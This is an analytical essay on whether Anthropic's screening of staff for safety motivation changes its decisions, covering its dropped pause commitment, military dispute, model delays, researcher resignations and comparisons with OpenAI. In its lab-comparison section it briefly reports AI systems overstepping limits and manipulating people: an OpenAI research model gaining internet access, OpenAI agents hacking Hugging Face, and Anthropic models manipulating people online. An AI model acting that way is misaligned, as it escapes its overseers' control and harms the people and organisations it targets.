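Anthropic could pay cash instead of shares to the people who judge its models' safety. But if the cash were worth much less, the company would struggle to attract researchers who care about safety but also want to be rich, and there are probably a lot of them. A colleague who calls for an expensive delay is also easier to believe if they own shares and the delay would cost them a few million dollars too.

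## Does a safety-motivated workforce make a lab act more safely?

Even if everyone at Anthropic cared enough about safety to give up money for it, the company might still act much like its rivals. Employees' motives matter only if they change decisions, and a few leaders make the biggest ones. In 2026, with the culture interview in place throughout, those leaders kept a powerful model off the general market for four months and refused the US military unrestricted use of their technology, but they also dropped the company's best-known safety promise.

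### How motives could change what a lab does

Safety-motivated employees can influence a lab's safety most directly through everyday judgments, such as whether to investigate a worrying test result. Thousands of these small choices could matter more than any public announcement, though they give outsiders little evidence of how safely the lab acts.

Employees can also object to a plan and threaten to leave if leaders ignore them. The threat has force because top researchers are hard to replace and often go to a competitor. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just fired, saying he had not been consistently candid. He returned within days. Staff had overruled the board, whose job was to restrain the company. That is a reason to care about what staff want, and therefore to screen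 them.

Employees' motives can matter even when nobody objects. A chief executive who delays a model needs employees to accept a possible fall in the share price while competitors catch up. If most of them joined for the money, a delay might drive them away. A workforce committed to safety makes it easier for leaders to be cautious if they already want to be, but it may have little effect on leaders who don't.

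Dario Amodei also thinks hiring puts pressure on other labs, so he asks recruits to tell the companies they rejected what drew them to Anthropic. According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies*, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that these explanations have often led those companies to look more closely at Anthropic's policies. This pressure works only if a rival loses people it wanted, believes their explanation and would rather copy the practice than keep losing them.

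Rivals have copied at least one practice, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But governments and outside researchers were asking for such policies at the same time, so it is hard to know how much the recruits' explanations contributed.

### Costly choices, or good business?

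According to Axios, Anthropic lost government contracts because it refused a deal that would have given the US military unrestricted use of its models. The company had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, as The Next Web reported that October in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

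Anthropic did not refuse all military work. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that the Pentagon relied heavily on Anthropic's technology during its war on Iran.

Anthropic was also slow to release Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattack and defense. Amodei says the company first had models of this class in February 2026 but limited them to a small group of partners working on cyber defense until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. Amodei listed the delay as one of nine decisions that were good for safety and bad for business. Another was to adopt biological safeguards so strict that, he says, biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point against Claude.

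Axios cautions that neither refusing the military nor limiting Mythos clearly reduced Anthropic's revenue. The Claude app reached first place in the US app store charts after the dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic now has to publish accounts as a public company, but these can't show how much it would have earned if it had not refused.

The delay that Amodei announced in his November essay has the same problem. Anthropic pushed back pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others,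 including several senior leaders, mainly from teams that build its models.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the delay. An employee with $20 million in shares would have been about $1.4 million richer on paper. The delay may not have caused the rise, because rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating that weekend. Still, this was the company's first major decision about a model since going public, and the share price did not fall in response.

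All of these choices fit a company whose staff care about safety, but they also fit one that profits from being seen as careful. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organized the day before the share sale, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It has more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. If the accusation is right, cautious decisions may help the company hire committed people even if those people did not cause the decisions.

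### The promise that Anthropic dropped

The original RSP committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced this policy with a version without that commitment.

Anthropic defended the change partly by citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, Firstpost reported. A lab that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also promised more transparency and accountability. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review of those reports. These are real additions, and outside reviewers may catch problems that a promise to pause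 would not have revealed.

But a promise to pause is mainly useful when competition makes pausing hard, so a company that drops the promise because of competition drops it when it is most needed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many close observers consider the commitment broken and now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. Thezvi also asks why any other lab should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. The pressure on rivals can therefore also weaken safety, because they can copy a dropped commitment as easily as a safeguard.

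Little is known about how Anthropic's staff reacted, but they did not revolt publicly as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Perhaps most employees found the company's reasons convincing, which would be unsurprising since it had selected them partly for accepting its strategy. Others may have objected privately without success. Either way, employees who had passed the culture interview did not prevent the change.

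Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model, although it no longer had a rule that might have required it to. Its defenders can reasonably say that good judgment served the same purpose as the old rule. However, Amodei and his colleagues will also judge whether the model is safe enough to proceed in January. Without the rule, more depends on the motives of the people at the company. Removing it therefore makes screening more important, though it also casts doubt on what screening has achieved.

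### Trusting the leaders

Some critics within effective altruism argue that Anthropic's leaders have misled the people who trusted them. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account did push the frontier. Some employees have replied that holding back was a priority for a while but never an explicit commitment.

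The critics also say that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety laws. Amodei lists the company's role in California's SB 53, a law requiring labs to publish safety frameworks, among his nine costly decisions. He wrote that he was proud of the company's record but conceded that it could have handled some criticism better. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains true to its vision of putting safety and people at the center.

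The criticism that matters most for the culture interview is about how leaders handle their staff's doubts. Employees describe meetings and chat channels where people ask Amodei hard questions and he gives answers they find compelling. The critics think these compelling answers should worry employees. If he has left investors with a false impression, he could do the same to employees, and those who feel reassured will not object or threaten to leave. The trust the interview is meant to support would then make staff easier to manage and less of a check on the leaders.

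Employees can reply that they know more than the critics do, because they see confidential test results and can watch whether a leader's private explanations match what the company later does. Amodei's answers may also be compelling because they are right. The critics suggest that employees write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. This seems sensible even for someone who trusts Amodei completely, because a written standard makes it harder to accept a series of small retreats that they would have refused all at once.

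### Leaving and staying

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026, about two weeks before the new RSP came out. In his resignation letter, quoted by Global News, he said he was proud of his work but had often seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". He was also worried about bioterrorism and other crises besides AI, so his departure was not simply a judgment on Anthropic.

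Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, resigned in September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that he was leaving the industry. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that their safety work was inadequate, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who could see the danger kept going because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

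Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But he also thought the company was trying its best, and he stayed. It reflects well on Anthropic's culture that a senior employee could write this, though it is less reassuring that the person in charge of the problem had no plan for it while the company kept building better models.

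A resignation like Coxon's is evidence that the screen can select committed people, because it shows that Anthropic had hired someone willing to give up a very well-paid career over safety. But he had concluded that he could not change enough from inside, which is evidence that hiring such people has limited influence on what the lab does. Such resignations also leave fewer committed people at the lab. In the invented example from the previous section, 140 of the 300 people who passed the interview were committed. If half of those 140 resigned, the committed share would fall from 47% to 30%.

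Employees who leave a lab can still change it from outside. Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower AI development, within a week of Coxon's resignation. The argument is long and he had probably been working on it for some time, so the timing is weak evidence that the resignation prompted it. By late November, Anthropic was also facing protests outside its offices and open criticism from former allies, any of which might have contributed to the training delay. Amodei described the delay as proactive and said that no security incident had caused it.

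Shortly before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that many former colleagues are terrified of what they are building but feel trapped in a race. He thinks competition pushes every lab to underinvest in safety, and that companies that agreed to slow down together could face antitrust claims. If he is right, better motives inside one company have a limited effect.

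In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier labs (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, 2026). He admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He grants that researchers have real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argues that safety efforts inside the companies are not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio has a stake in the matter, since he is recruiting for LawZero, his own nonprofit AI lab.

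Whether his advice is good probably depends on the job. Someone like Coxon, whose work makes models more capable, can slow a lab slightly by leaving. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would still build the models but might understand them less well. Benton's choice suggests that a safety researcher could instead do similar work for an organization that can tell the public what it finds.

### Comparing the labs

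If screening had a large effect, Anthropic should behave noticeably better than labs that screen less. Miles Brundage says that OpenAI has hired many people who are ignorant of its mission. Yet OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the lab paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic's delay is longer and did not follow an incident, which is a point in its favor. But OpenAI, which has no known equivalent of the culture interview, also stopped when it was sufficiently alarmed.

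Safety incidents also don't show a clear difference between the two companies. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, while Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. Benton considers the OpenAI incident more severe but thinks Anthropic's better record is partly luck.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks outside experts to grade the labs. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, with Anthropic slightly ahead on points, and Google DeepMind received a C. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at or beyond human level. The institute is unlikely to be biased toward Anthropic, because its chair, Max Tegmark, later signed the MisAnthropic Statement. However, the grades predate the RSP rewrite and the other events of 2026.

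Even a much larger gap would be hard to attribute to hiring. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and they created the culture interview. They might have made the same cautious decisions with an ordinary workforce. According to Tangermann, law professor Ann Lipton told The Verge that the founders and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust "are the ones who actually have governance power". The trust is meant to protect the company's mission, but a former employee doubted that it has any meaningful power. If that is right, only the founders have the power Lipton described.

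A lab's commercial position also affects how it acts. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was beating OpenAI. A company in that position can survive delays that would ruin a weaker one, and it also has more to gain if everyone slows down.

### Evidence from health workers

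The nearest causal evidence comes from recruitment experiments in public health. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and Lee (2020) worked with a national recruitment drive for health workers in Zambia. They randomly assigned 48 districts to advertisements that emphasized either serving the community or career prospects. The job was the same, so later differences between the two groups of workers should reflect who applied and who got the job.

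The career advertisements attracted applicants who cared less about helping others on average, but this difference appeared only among the less talented applicants, whom the selection panels mostly rejected. The people hired through the career advertisements were more talented and about as motivated to help. They made 29% more household visits, and child malnutrition in their areas was 25% lower.

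In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied what candidates in Uganda heard about likely earnings in a new job promoting health in villages. Higher expected earnings brought more applicants and made vacancies easier to fill. They also made the job seem less useful to the community, which discouraged the people who most wanted to help. Such people, when hired, stayed longer and performed better.

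The two results are compatible. In Zambia, the panels could choose talented, motivated people from a larger pool, while in Uganda, high pay kept some of the best candidates out of the pool. Like the panels in Zambia, Anthropic has many strong applicants to choose from. But its employees' enormous wealth may make the job look less like a sacrifice for the public good and so put off some committed people, as high pay did in Uganda.

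Neither experiment tested whether motivated workers change what an organization decides to do. The health workers carried out programs that others had designed, and almost everyone agrees that reducing child malnutrition is good. There is less agreement about building more capable AI. A committed employee who believes the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead may work especially hard to keep it there, including on pretraining, the work Coxon quit.
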